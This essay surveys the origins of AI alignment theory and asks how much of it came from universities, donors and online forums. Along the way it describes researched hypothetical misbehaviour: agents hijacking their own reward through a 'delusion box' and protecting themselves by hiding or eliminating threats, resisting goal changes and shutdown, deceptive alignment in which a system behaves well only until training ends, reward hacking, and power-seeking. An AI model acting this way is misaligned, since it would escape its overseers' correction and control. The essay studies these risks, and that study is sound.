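Another view is that donors paid for more research but didn't supply its ideas. The dates support this for Open Philanthropy, whose funding came after both founding Berkeley models. There is weaker support for it in the case of the Long-Term Future Fund, whose manager was less enthusiastic about the topic than his grantee was. Both donors looked for people already working on the problem and said they wanted to give them more time for it.

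But people with more time also have more ideas. Garber and colleagues were working at CHAI when they extended the off-switch game to players with private information. CHAI also supported three of the power-seeking paper's five authors. Some of these researchers might have written the same papers elsewhere, but students who had joined ordinary robotics laboratories would probably have spent their doctorates on robotics.

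Hadfield-Menell worked on motion planning for robots early in his doctorate, and he had changed subjects before Open Philanthropy funded the centre. The Future of Life Institute is the only donor that could have influenced that decision, because its grants began in 2015. He or Russell may have turned to alignment because of its money, in which case a donor helped to bring about the first theorems on assistance games. Otherwise, the institute funded work that was already under way, as Open Philanthropy did on a larger scale a year later.

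## What has been produced with neither philanthropic money nor forum ties?

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved a theorem about how to give a machine hints without changing its goal. It was published before MIRI or any of the forums existed, and sixteen years before the Future of Life Institute made its first grants, so none of them can have influenced it.

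### Hints that leave the goal alone

A machine that earns points only when it finishes a task may take a very long time to learn anything, so designers often add small rewards for progress. Suppose the coffee robot gets 3 extra points whenever it arrives at the coffee machine. If it walks back and forth, it can arrive on every second step, and with a discount factor of 0.9 those bonuses are worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8 points. Fetching the coffee is worth less than 12, even with one bonus included, so the robot will keep walking back and forth and never fetch it.

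The remedy is to give each state a score Φ, called its potential, and to pay the robot only for changes in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 3 at the machine and 0 elsewhere, arriving earns 2.7 points. Leaving on the next step loses 3 points, or 2.7 after discounting, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole run all the hints cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in this kind of training to bonuses that didn't have this form.

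The reward functions with and without such hints are an unhackable pair by Skalse and colleagues' definition. So this is a theorem about how a machine's aims can drift from its designer's, and it was produced without forums or philanthropic money. But it assumes that the designer started with the right reward function. If that function ignores the vase, a robot with perfect hints would still break it.

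Inverse reinforcement learning is meant for designers who don't have the right reward function. Russell (1998) proposed it in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, he and Ng worked out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. In the coffee example, suppose a broken vase takes c points off the owner's reward. The short cut is then worth about 8.79 − c to her and the long way about 8.54. If she takes the long way, c must be more than about 0.25, but it could be 1 or 1,000. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which her choice beats the alternatives by the widest margin. On its own, that rule would favour the largest penalty allowed.

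Their successors continued the work for practical reasons. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng pointed out that it is hard to specify exactly how a good driver balances competing goals, so they had a machine learn this from an expert. Abbeel later co-wrote the assistance-game paper. Forum members came to this work as readers, and LessWrong has a page explaining Russell's motives in 1998.

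### An assistant that guesses the goal

In 2007, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a first model of how a robot that has inferred a goal can act usefully on it. This was two years before LessWrong opened and nine years before assistance games. The full version appeared under the same title in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2014. The intended applications were software that sorts email or helps people with disabilities do their chores.

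In their model, a person starts with one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. She and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything she does, but not her goal, and its reward is hers. After each of her actions a in state s, it updates the probability of each goal g by Bayes' rule:

new P(g) ∝ old P(g) × π(a | s, g)

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that she takes action a in state s if her goal is g. Suppose she is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and she opens the left cupboard 80% of the time when she wants coffee and 20% of the time when she wants tea. If she opens it, the probability that she wants coffee rises from 50% to 80%. The assistant then picks an action that looks good on average across her possible goals, and that action may be to do nothing.

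Fern and Tadepalli showed in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010) that choosing an assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. This means that no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. The hard cases involve people who reveal nothing about their goal until it is too late to help.

So they also studied an easier case, in which the assistant offers to help with one action before each of her steps. If the action suits her goal, she accepts and gains a point. Otherwise she ignores the offer and loses nothing. A simple rule works well here. The assistant eliminates every goal that doesn't fit her behaviour so far, then offers help with the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their original probabilities.

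Each refusal then at least halves the total probability of the goals still on the list. If the goals that fit her actual choice had made up more than half, the assistant would have offered help with that choice instead. With 8 equally likely goals it makes at most 3 mistakes, and with 1,024 it makes at most 10. No assistant could do far better, because in some cases with 1,024 goals any assistant makes at least 5 mistakes on average.

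Assistants built on the general model also saved people substantial work in two game-like experiments. In a test on finding folders, the general method compared well with software designed specifically for that task.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal model as a special case of their own model, which adds a person who chooses to teach. Fern and colleagues assume that the person is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant", so the rule π that describes her behaviour is fixed in advance. Unlike the human in the game with paperclips and staples, she would never give up a little reward to make herself understood.

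The 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues credits no philanthropic funder. It acknowledges DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office, all of them public and three of them military. Its authors' known contacts with the alignment community came later. Fern spoke at MIRI in 2016, and Tadepalli supervised Turner and co-authored the power-seeking paper.

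American defence agencies funded a model of a machine that serves a goal only the human knows, which is the central idea of assistance games. Someone who defends the necessity claim could answer that this work is engineering, and that nobody treated it as alignment theory until Berkeley cited it. That is partly fair, because the friendlier case assumes that the assistant can't make things worse and that the person can always ignore it, the two things that people who worry about powerful machines are least willing to assume.

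### Paying people for the wrong thing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge drawing on research about badly designed incentives for people. Kerr's 1975 paper on rewarding A while hoping for B is mostly a collection of examples, such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote professors for research. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained mathematically why this happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them.

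A made-up example illustrates their argument. A teacher is willing to work 8 hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Her school values both test preparation, which it can measure, and curiosity, which it can't. Suppose x hours spent on either are worth 10√x to the school. On a fixed salary, she spends 4 hours on each, as the school asks, and produces 20 + 20 = 40. If the school offers a bonus for test scores, she works 9 hours and spends them all on test preparation, which produces 30, a quarter less than before.

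Holmström and Milgrom concluded that paying no bonus can be best, even when one of the tasks is perfectly measurable. The coffee robot has the same problem, since its owner rewarded the coffee and not the vase. But paying no bonus works only if the teacher already has some desire to do her job. A robot that earned the same reward whatever it did would have no reason to fetch anything.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley argued that employees have desires of their own, whereas a machine is misaligned only because its designer failed to specify the right reward function. If we could write that function down, they argued, we could simply program it in. This now looks too optimistic, because the CoinRun agents had a correct reward function and still learned to run to the wall. Machines may resemble employees more than the group thought.

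None of this economics is about AI, and it can't by itself refute the claim that alignment theory needed forums and philanthropy. But it shows that the theory of misdirected incentives was a mature academic subject well before anyone founded an alignment forum.

### A machine that pays itself

A sufficiently capable machine might not do its task at all if it could gain access to its own reward signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) analysed this problem using a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They modelled the agent on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power.

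An agent that learns from reward will use the box as soon as it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it could earn honestly. With the box it can pay itself 1 at every step, so using it is worth at least p. Working honestly is worth at most pr + (1 − p), where the second term generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The box wins when

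p > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work gives a reward of 0.5, the agent starts deluding itself once it is about 67% sure. At a reward of 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure.

Agents that seek a fixed goal or try to predict their observations also use the box, because it lets them feed themselves whatever counts as success. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to rely on the box, since it learns nothing from messages it wrote itself. That agent behaves as its designers intended, but only if they wanted it to gain knowledge rather than do some other task, such as fetching coffee.

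Ring and Orseau then let the surroundings read and overwrite the agent's program. They compared the reward-learner with a survival agent, which gets 1 point for every step on which its original code is intact. In a simple case, where the only possible replacement is a program that always gets 0, the two agents behave identically if both know how their world works. The reward-learner can give itself a reward of 1 at every step as long as it keeps running, so it only has itself left to protect. The paper adds that an agent that wants to delude itself about reaching a goal might first look for a safe place to do so, "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating".

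This is very close to what people on the forums feared, and it was published a year before Bostrom's paper on instrumental goals. Ring and Orseau call most of their claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", rather than presenting theorems with proofs. Ring worked at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and Orseau at a French public laboratory for agricultural research, neither an obvious recipient of money from donors worried about superintelligence. Their references are to Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ray Solomonoff and their own earlier work, including a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, on agents that can rewrite their own code.

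According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky had already argued on the SL4 mailing list that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau may have reached the same idea independently or picked it up without citing it. Their formal model later influenced work at MIRI, where Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a similar one in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* to study agents that approve changes to themselves only when they can find a suitable proof.

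After that, the two groups are hard to separate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison offered a solution in which the agent scores its model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that scores whether there is coffee on the table, according to its best model of the kitchen, gains nothing by painting a cup on its camera lens. The model does need to be accurate, and Hibbard illustrates the danger of a bad one with a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. But his later paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, lists his affiliations as Wisconsin and MIRI, so it doesn't count as work produced with neither philanthropic money nor forum ties.

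### Keeping options open on purpose

Daniel Polani and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire approached survival from biology and robotics. In 2005 they defined an agent's empowerment as the most information its actions could carry into what it later senses:

E = max I(A; S′)

The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions A, and S′ is the later sensed state. When every action has a predictable effect, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. A robot that can reach four different places has 2 bits of empowerment, while a switched-off robot has 0 bits because it has only one possible future.

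An agent that maximizes its own empowerment will avoid shutdown, but only because its designers built it to value having options. Turner and colleagues asked whether agents with other goals would also behave this way. That possibility is more worrying, and establishing it requires a proof.

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Polani suggested that a robot should also protect the empowerment of the people around it, as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Breaking the off switch would remove one of the owner's options, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone without guessing what she wants. The weakness is that the measure counts options regardless of which ones matter, so the robot might try to stop its owner from selling a car she no longer needs. The 2005 definition of empowerment is better evidence than the 2017 proposal against the claim that alignment theory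 needed forums and philanthropy, because by 2017 a researcher could hardly have missed the public argument about dangerous AI.

### What these researchers left alone

The same difficulty affects nearly all recent theory. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, from 2025, proves its results about a problem that MIRI named and defined, so it isn't evidence that universities would have posed the problem unprompted, whoever paid for the proofs. Work that applies social choice theory to AI has more independent origins. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and his result also applies to training a chatbot on conflicting judgments. But Arrow's theorem is about voters, and the people who now apply it to machines already know why alignment researchers care.

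The independent work is strongest on how agents learn goals and on bad incentives, and almost none of it covers deception. The 2014 assistant shares the interests of the person it helps and cannot lie to her. Economists' extensive work on concealment is about employees, and in the delusion box only the agent itself is deceived.

Ring and Orseau did study resistance to shutdown in their survival agents, but they asked what such an agent would do, not how to make it accept correction. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016), a later paper in the same tradition, shows how different those questions are. It concludes that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals. A coffee robot built this way would refuse to give itself the easier goal of sitting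 still. It would have the same reason to stop its owner from changing its goal after it broke the vase, which is the behaviour Soares and colleagues had set out to prevent.

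## What share of influential alignment theory came from universities?

Universities produced between a tenth and just over half of the best-known ideas in alignment theory, depending on how one counts. The range is wide because people disagree about which work is theory, how to measure its influence, and whether a donor-funded institute inside a university counts as academic. The available records are also biased, because scholarly indexes leave out most forum posts, and lists compiled on the forums favour work their members already know.

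### What the existing counts leave out

Even estimates of the field's size differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, using a classifier trained on a deliberately broad definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, included 383 papers. They searched two scholarly databases in November 2023, followed up references from eleven influential papers, and screened 2,783 candidates.

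Few of those 383 papers are about alignment theory. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as how a classifier copes with mislabelled training data. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include corrigibility and agents that rewrite their own code in it. About 10% of the papers present algorithms with proofs, but many of those proofs concern error bounds or whether a system stays within fixed constraints. The review leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so it can't be used to compare universities with forums.

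The eleven papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from are better evidence of influence, because the two chose them as highly influential before counting anything. They include Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning and the Berkeley paper on assistance games, but also two preprints with lead authors at companies or laboratories, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety via Debate*.

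A year later, the same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), loosened their rules for including papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they collected 1,780 safety papers, partly by adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They explain that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that new work often comes out as preprints and blog posts.

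Roytburg and Miller (2025), by contrast, excluded preprints in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They found 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Yet they begin their own history of AI safety with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worries into a technical agenda. Their method would have missed that paper because it is a preprint from 2016.

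The results are very different when counts include the forums. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) compared 2,138 texts from the Alignment Forum with 707 from the preprint server arXiv, so three quarters of the texts came from the forum. They found that theoretical topics leaned towards the forum and applied ones towards arXiv. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

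This is good evidence that alignment theorists often published their work on a forum. But a forum post is usually smaller than a paper, and Kirchner and colleagues' early arXiv counts were incomplete. Where someone publishes also doesn't show where they work. Turner posted on LessWrong as a doctoral student at Oregon State, and MIRI put some of its papers on arXiv.

### How a rule for inclusion can decide the answer

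In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) tried to list research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with very large effects on the world. Their core collection has about 360 papers and reports from 2016 to 2020, all from 17 organizations interested in the subject. The four largest producers of technical work were DeepMind, OpenAI and two university centres, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

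Riedel and Deibel included only papers motivated by transformative AI, and excluded any that its authors would probably have written without that concern. This rule is sensible for helping donors compare organizations, which was one of their aims. But it would exclude work like Fern and colleagues' model of an assistant with a hidden goal, however much later theory owed to it. The database therefore can't be used to find out whether alignment theory could have come from people who weren't worried about advanced AI.

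Riedel and Deibel also collected some papers from outside the 17 organizations, though less thoroughly. These made up 19 of 92 technical papers (21%) in 2019 and 32 of 82 (39%) in 2020. Riedel and Deibel warn against drawing strong conclusions from their 2020 figures. In comments on the EA Forum copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of them conceded that the list was biased towards safety organizations, and seemingly towards small ones because they were more likely to answer emails.

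### Papers or citations?

Counting papers rather than citations can also change whether universities seem to lead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared six American universities with five AI companies on research into generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| | Universities | Companies |
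|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

The universities wrote 70% of the papers but received 40% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

These figures cover all kinds of research on language models and similar systems, and they begin after most of the ideas in this debate had appeared. They also depend on which papers the database includes. OpenAlex, the main database Strauss and colleagues used, had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. An OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations still seems to be missing. Coverage of forum posts is worse. Riedel and Deibel point out that Google Scholar doesn't count citations to them at all.

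Rankings by citation can change quickly too. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* ranked Google first among producers of highly cited safety articles, but the next edition ranked Carnegie Mellon first.

Another way to measure influence is to look at what people are working on now. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers arXiv papers and Alignment Forum posts, and contains about 800 links. Its website matches research agendas to problems, and lists 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values but only 6 that address corrigibility. Inverse reinforcement learning was meant to solve the first problem, but the review's heading for that problem, "Value is fragile and hard to specify", echoes the title of a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky. The number of agendas therefore doesn't show how to divide the credit between him and Russell.

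### Ideas that began in nonprofits and laboratories

None of these studies traces individual ideas, so we have to look at where the ideas came from. Several of the most influential ideas concern how to get honest answers from a machine that knows more than its overseers, a subject the independent academic work hardly touched.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who won. Suppose the question is whether a 1,000-page safety report contains a serious error. The judge can't read all of it, but if one debater says there is an error on page 612, the judge can read that page. The other debater can then point to a footnote that corrects it.

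Irving and colleagues connected this to complexity theory. If a judge can check only short arguments, a single adviser with a written proof can convince the judge of the answer to any problem in the class NP. Two debaters who play perfectly can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is at least as large and probably much larger. The proof relies on ideas that university computer scientists worked out in the 1980s, but nobody seems to have proposed using them to supervise AI this way before. The result doesn't cover imperfect debaters or human judges who fall for bad arguments.

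Amplification, which Christiano developed on his blog and then at OpenAI, starts with a person and a weak assistant. The person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives each to a copy of the assistant. A new assistant then learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the process repeats with this better assistant. This is meant to make the assistant more capable while it learns only from work that a person supervises. The method fails if some hard questions can't be split up, or if small errors grow from one round to the next.

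In 2021 Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a kitchen robot's camera shows coffee on the table only because a cup is painted on the lens, and the robot knows about the paint. Its owner wants to train it to answer questions honestly, so she rewards correct answers in cases she can check. A robot that reports what it knows will do well in this training, but so will one that reports what she would believe from looking at the picture. Their answers differ only when the picture is misleading, which is when she most needs the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann had found a similar ambiguity in human behaviour.

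Deceptive alignment is a more worrying version of the same difficulty. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, working on a project connected with MIRI, asked what would happen if training produced a system with its own goal. If the system understood that its trainers would change it for behaving badly, it would have a reason to behave well until training ended. The coffee robot, for example, might care only about a tidy counter but make excellent coffee while its owner was still adjusting it.

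MIRI also produced ideas that weren't about deception. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should aim for people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The proposal has been influential as a description of the goal, but not as a method, because nobody knows how to compute it.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on mild optimization is much more precise. Her agent starts from some ordinary range of behaviour, such as what people usually do, and picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of it instead of always choosing the action with the highest score. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as before. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster once in 10,000 times, the agent's does so at most once in 1,000. However, the agent rarely finds the best action, and the guarantee is only as good as the ordinary behaviour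 the agent starts from.

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also at MIRI, gave the name "embedded agency" to a group of problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about. A Markov decision process treats a kitchen robot as if it were outside the kitchen and no one inside could ever damage or fully understand it. Orseau and Ring had already published a formal model of an embedded agent in 2012, so a public research laboratory worked on the subject before a nonprofit made it popular.

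### A tally of eighteen ideas

The tally below, compiled for this reference, covers eighteen named ideas and credits each to the work that researchers most often treat as its source. Both the choice of ideas and the attributions are matters of judgement. "Same" means that the source contains the first formal version.

| Idea | Usual source | Lead author's workplace | Peer-reviewed venue | First formal version | Who paid |
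|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Ng and Russell, 2000 | Berkeley | ICML | Same | Probably ordinary research funders |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky, 2004 | MIRI | None | None | MIRI's donors |
| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, 2008 | His own company | AGI conference | Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016 | His own company |
| Delusion box | Ring and Orseau, 2011 | IDSIA | AGI conference | Same | Probably ordinary research funders |
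| Orthogonality | Bostrom, 2012 | Oxford | *Minds and Machines* | None | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Corrigibility | Soares and colleagues, 2015 | MIRI | AAAI workshop | Same | MIRI's donors |
| Assistance games | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Berkeley | NeurIPS | Same | DARPA, National Science Foundation, possibly Future of Life Institute |
| Mild optimization | Taylor, 2016 | MIRI | AAAI workshop | Same | MIRI's donors |
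| Reward hacking | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Google | None | Skalse and colleagues, 2022 | Mainly Google and OpenAI |
| Impact measures | Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017 | Oxford | None | Same | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Debate | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | OpenAI | None | Same | OpenAI |
| Amplification | Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | OpenAI | None | Same | OpenAI |
| Embedded agency | Demski and Garrabrant, 2018 | MIRI | None | Orseau and Ring, 2012 | MIRI's donors |
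| Deceptive alignment | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | MIRI | None | None | Mainly MIRI's donors |
| Goal misgeneralization | Langosco and colleagues, 2021 | Cambridge | ICML | Same | Unclear |
| Causal incentives | Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | DeepMind | AAAI | Same | Mainly DeepMind |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Christiano and colleagues, 2021 | Alignment Research Center | None | None | The centre's donors |
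| Scientist AI | Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Montreal | None | Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Bengio's group, later LawZero's donors |

Universities produced 7 of the 18 ideas (39%) if the only requirement is that the lead author worked at a university or an institute attached to one. If the author, venue, funding and intellectual background must all be academic, only inverse reinforcement learning and the delusion box qualify (11%). The delusion box is doubtful, because Yudkowsky had discussed a similar problem on a mailing list. Assistance games fail to qualify only because Russell had funding from the Future of Life Institute.

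The loose figure depends heavily on two coding decisions. If one university author is enough for an idea to count, three more qualify, because Armstrong, at Oxford, co-wrote the corrigibility paper, *Concrete Problems* had co-authors at Stanford and Berkeley, and Carey co-wrote the paper on causal incentives. That makes 10 of 18, or 56%. If instead only lead authors count, but the Future of Humanity Institute is treated as a donor-funded nonprofit that happened to be at Oxford, orthogonality and impact measures drop out, leaving 5 of 18, or 28%.

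The choice of ideas matters at least as much. Consider adding five more results from earlier sections: Ng and colleagues' theorem about hints, the off-switch game, inverse reward design, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about preferences, and the power-seeking theorems. All five had lead authors at universities, so the loose figure would rise to 12 of 23, just over half. Adding five more ideas from MIRI could lower it just as easily. Lists taken from the headings of independent surveys, such as Ji, Qiu and colleagues' *AI Alignment* (2023), would be harder to skew this way, although survey writers also have to choose what to include.

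Universities do somewhat better at turning ideas into mathematics. Fourteen of the eighteen ideas have a formal version, and for seven of those, lead authors at universities wrote the first. For example, a preprint led by a Google researcher made reward hacking prominent, and six years later Skalse and colleagues defined it and proved when it can happen. Of the four ideas without a formal version, three came from nonprofits.

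Alignment theory could become influential without peer review. Nine of the eighteen sources are listed with no peer-reviewed venue, including two whose lead authors were at universities. *Concrete Problems* and the debate paper became standard references as preprints. Authors may have little reason to spend a year getting a paper into a conference if it is already well known.

The tally also gives more support to the claim that alignment theory needed philanthropy than to the claim that it needed forums. Only embedded agency, deceptive alignment and eliciting latent knowledge reached most of their early readers through the Alignment Forum, and deceptive alignment also came out as a preprint at about the same time. By contrast, ten of the ideas came from organizations that depended at least partly on philanthropy. Six came from MIRI or the Alignment Research Center, and two from the Future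 of Humanity Institute, which also relied on donations. The other two, debate and amplification, came from OpenAI when it was still a nonprofit, a year after Open Philanthropy had pledged it $30 million. Some of the researchers behind these ten ideas could probably have found other employers, though.

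## Can peer review and public grants do what forums and philanthropists did?

Half of the eighteen ideas in the tally became influential without peer review. A forum publishes a piece the same day, at any length, to readers who like speculative questions and will answer in public. Conferences and journals take months and usually limit length, but peer review requires authors to define their terms, relate their work to earlier research and satisfy reviewers they didn't choose. Universities also consider peer-reviewed publications when they hire.

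Turner put the power-seeking theorems through both systems and revised them in public, so they are a good case for seeing what each contributed.

### How the power-seeking paper changed

In the December 2020 version, Turner and colleagues proved their main results for "neutral" beliefs about what an agent wants. Under a neutral belief, the reward in each state is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the agent is no more likely to favour one state than another. In the Pac-Man game that ends in death, a cherry or an apple, each ending has the same chance of being the best, so survival is optimal with probability 2/3. But someone who suspects that this agent likes dying could object that the result doesn't apply to it.

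The June 2021 version also covers such beliefs. Suppose someone thinks death has an 80% chance of being the best ending, and the cherry and the apple have 10% each. If the 80% is moved to the cherry or the apple instead, survival is optimal with probability 90%. So two of the three arrangements favour survival, although the person's original belief favours death. Certainty about the agent's reward function is a special case.

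NeurIPS had accepted the paper by October 2021. Turner and colleagues claim in the published abstract that "most reward functions" make it optimal to seek power in certain environments. They had narrowed one result, which originally covered agents with a discount factor close to 1, to agents that maximize average reward. Turner thought the earlier claim was stronger and still true, but it took more work to prove.

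The big step, from neutral beliefs to most beliefs, seems to have come from Turner himself. He had looked for a broader theorem on and off for half a year, half thinking that one had to exist but seeing no way to get there. Then he noticed that the relabelling of states in his original proof would also turn any reward function that favoured the smaller set of options into one that favoured the larger. The NeurIPS reviewers can't have prompted this, because he posted the new version on 1 June, within days of the submission deadline.

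Forum readers had more influence on how Turner stated his results. In the 2020 version, he and his colleagues wrote that actions that allow strictly more control over the future are "always" favoured, in a technical sense that was easy to miss. One reader replied with an example like that of a driver on a one-way street with five parking spaces. She has the most options at the first space. But if each space is equally likely to be the best, she should drive past the first one four times out of five, even though she loses options as she goes. Turner said he knew of such cases and agreed that the sentence was badly worded. The new abstract says instead that certain symmetries in the environment are sufficient for the result.

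A reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper found that the Pac-Man argument also depends on the ghosts moving predictably. If they move randomly, a player who stays alive can't be sure of reaching any particular final screen. Suppose, to simplify, that she can either die at once or accept a coin toss between the cherry and the apple. If the three endings are worth 10, 6 and 0 points, death is the best choice in four of the six ways to assign these values, because 6 points for certain is better than an even chance of 10 or 0. If she could choose any of the three endings with certainty, death would be best in only two.

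Filan found another gap while interviewing Turner in September 2021. He asked what would happen if the game showed the same "game over" screen no matter how well the player had done. Turner said that agents maximizing their average reward would then have no particular tendency to stay alive, and agreed that such agents would be a bad model of what to expect in that case.

The reader who brought up the ghosts also counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in the paper and couldn't find a simple description of the environments it covered. Turner conceded that the paper lacked the general principle. He said he had concentrated on survival partly because explaining the general condition would have taken up limited page space. The conference's page limit made the paper harder to understand, and readers got the explanation from a forum thread.

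### What precision was good for

The formal work still revealed things that years of informal argument had missed. Turner and colleagues' 2020 version includes a counterexample to the simplest reading of its title. In it, an agent can go either to a state with no further choices or to one with more POWER. If rewards tend to be high and the discount factor is 0.12, about 91% of optimal agents go to the state with less POWER.

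In his interview with Filan, Turner said that even very good philosophical arguments often gloss over things. The claim that agents tend to seek power could have turned out false, and under some narrow conditions it is. When he told people in the field about those conditions, some became suspicious of his model instead of the claim. He also thought the paper alone shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the real-world risk much, because it assumes optimal agents that can see everything.

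Academic habits also connected the work to other fields. The 2020 version compares POWER with empowerment, the measure of an agent's options that Polani's group had defined fifteen years earlier. It also mentions turnpike theory, a branch of economics about the best paths for accumulating capital. Forum writers can make such comparisons too, but nobody requires them to, and a common complaint is that they therefore rediscover known results.

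A conference paper also reaches people who would ignore a blog post. A commenter on Turner's forum essay *Looking back on my alignment PhD* had often referred DeepMind researchers to the power-seeking paper. The commenter thought a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's 2008 essay on the same idea.

### An influential paper that skipped the journals

Hubinger and his co-authors described deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which they published on the Alignment Forum and as a preprint but never in a journal.

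The central idea of Hubinger and his co-authors is that training searches for a system that scores well, and that this system may itself search for something. They call such a system a mesa-optimizer. It may be searching for the wrong thing even if its designers reward the right one, and they call the problem of preventing this "inner alignment". Two years later, Turner could use the term in his interview with Filan without explaining it.

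"Risks from Learned Optimization" has no theorems and gives engineers no test for whether a particular network is searching for anything. Conference reviewers would probably have asked for a test or an experiment, which would have been reasonable, since people on the forums went on arguing about what counts as a mesa-optimizer. But the CoinRun experiment, a clear example of a system that learned the wrong goal from the right reward, came out only in 2021. If Hubinger and his co-authors had waited for evidence like that, researchers would have lacked a convenient way to discuss the problem in the meantime.

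These authors may have been able to meet academic standards even though they chose a forum. One of them, Skalse, later proved the theorem about reward hacking and published it at NeurIPS. Journals also printed informal arguments about superintelligence, such as Bostrom's in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. The forum's main advantages for this kind of work were that it was quick and had the right readers.

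### Who finds the mistakes?

Alignment researchers often complain that academic reviewers won't take long-term risks seriously. Hadfield-Menell's recollection of what reviewers would accept in 2015 supports this complaint, but things had improved by 2020. That year, NeurIPS reviewed a paper on the brittleness of incentives in AI design. Its authors reported that most reviewers praised the importance of the problem and the soundness of the results. They accepted that they needed to write more clearly, justify their assumptions and connect the model to current applications. The request for current applications is awkward for researchers who study machines that don't exist yet, but reviewers can make it without refusing to consider the subject.

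A university can also discourage a topic before any reviewer sees it. Turner began his doctorate in computational chemistry. In his essay he recalls deciding that he would rather be expelled than miss a 2018 internship at CHAI, and then looking for a supervisor who would let him work on AI safety. He found one in Tadepalli, but a student in a department without such a supervisor would have had a harder choice.

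Forums also put pressure on writers. Turner writes that he worried about upvotes and about someone tearing his posts apart in the comments. When a high-status person wrote something confusing, Turner assumed he had misread it. Critics of the community have a related complaint. After two scholars published a critique of the methods used to study existential risk, one of them wrote that people had demanded far more evidence for its claims than for less political work. Some ideas the community liked had become widely accepted with almost no peer-reviewed research to support them.

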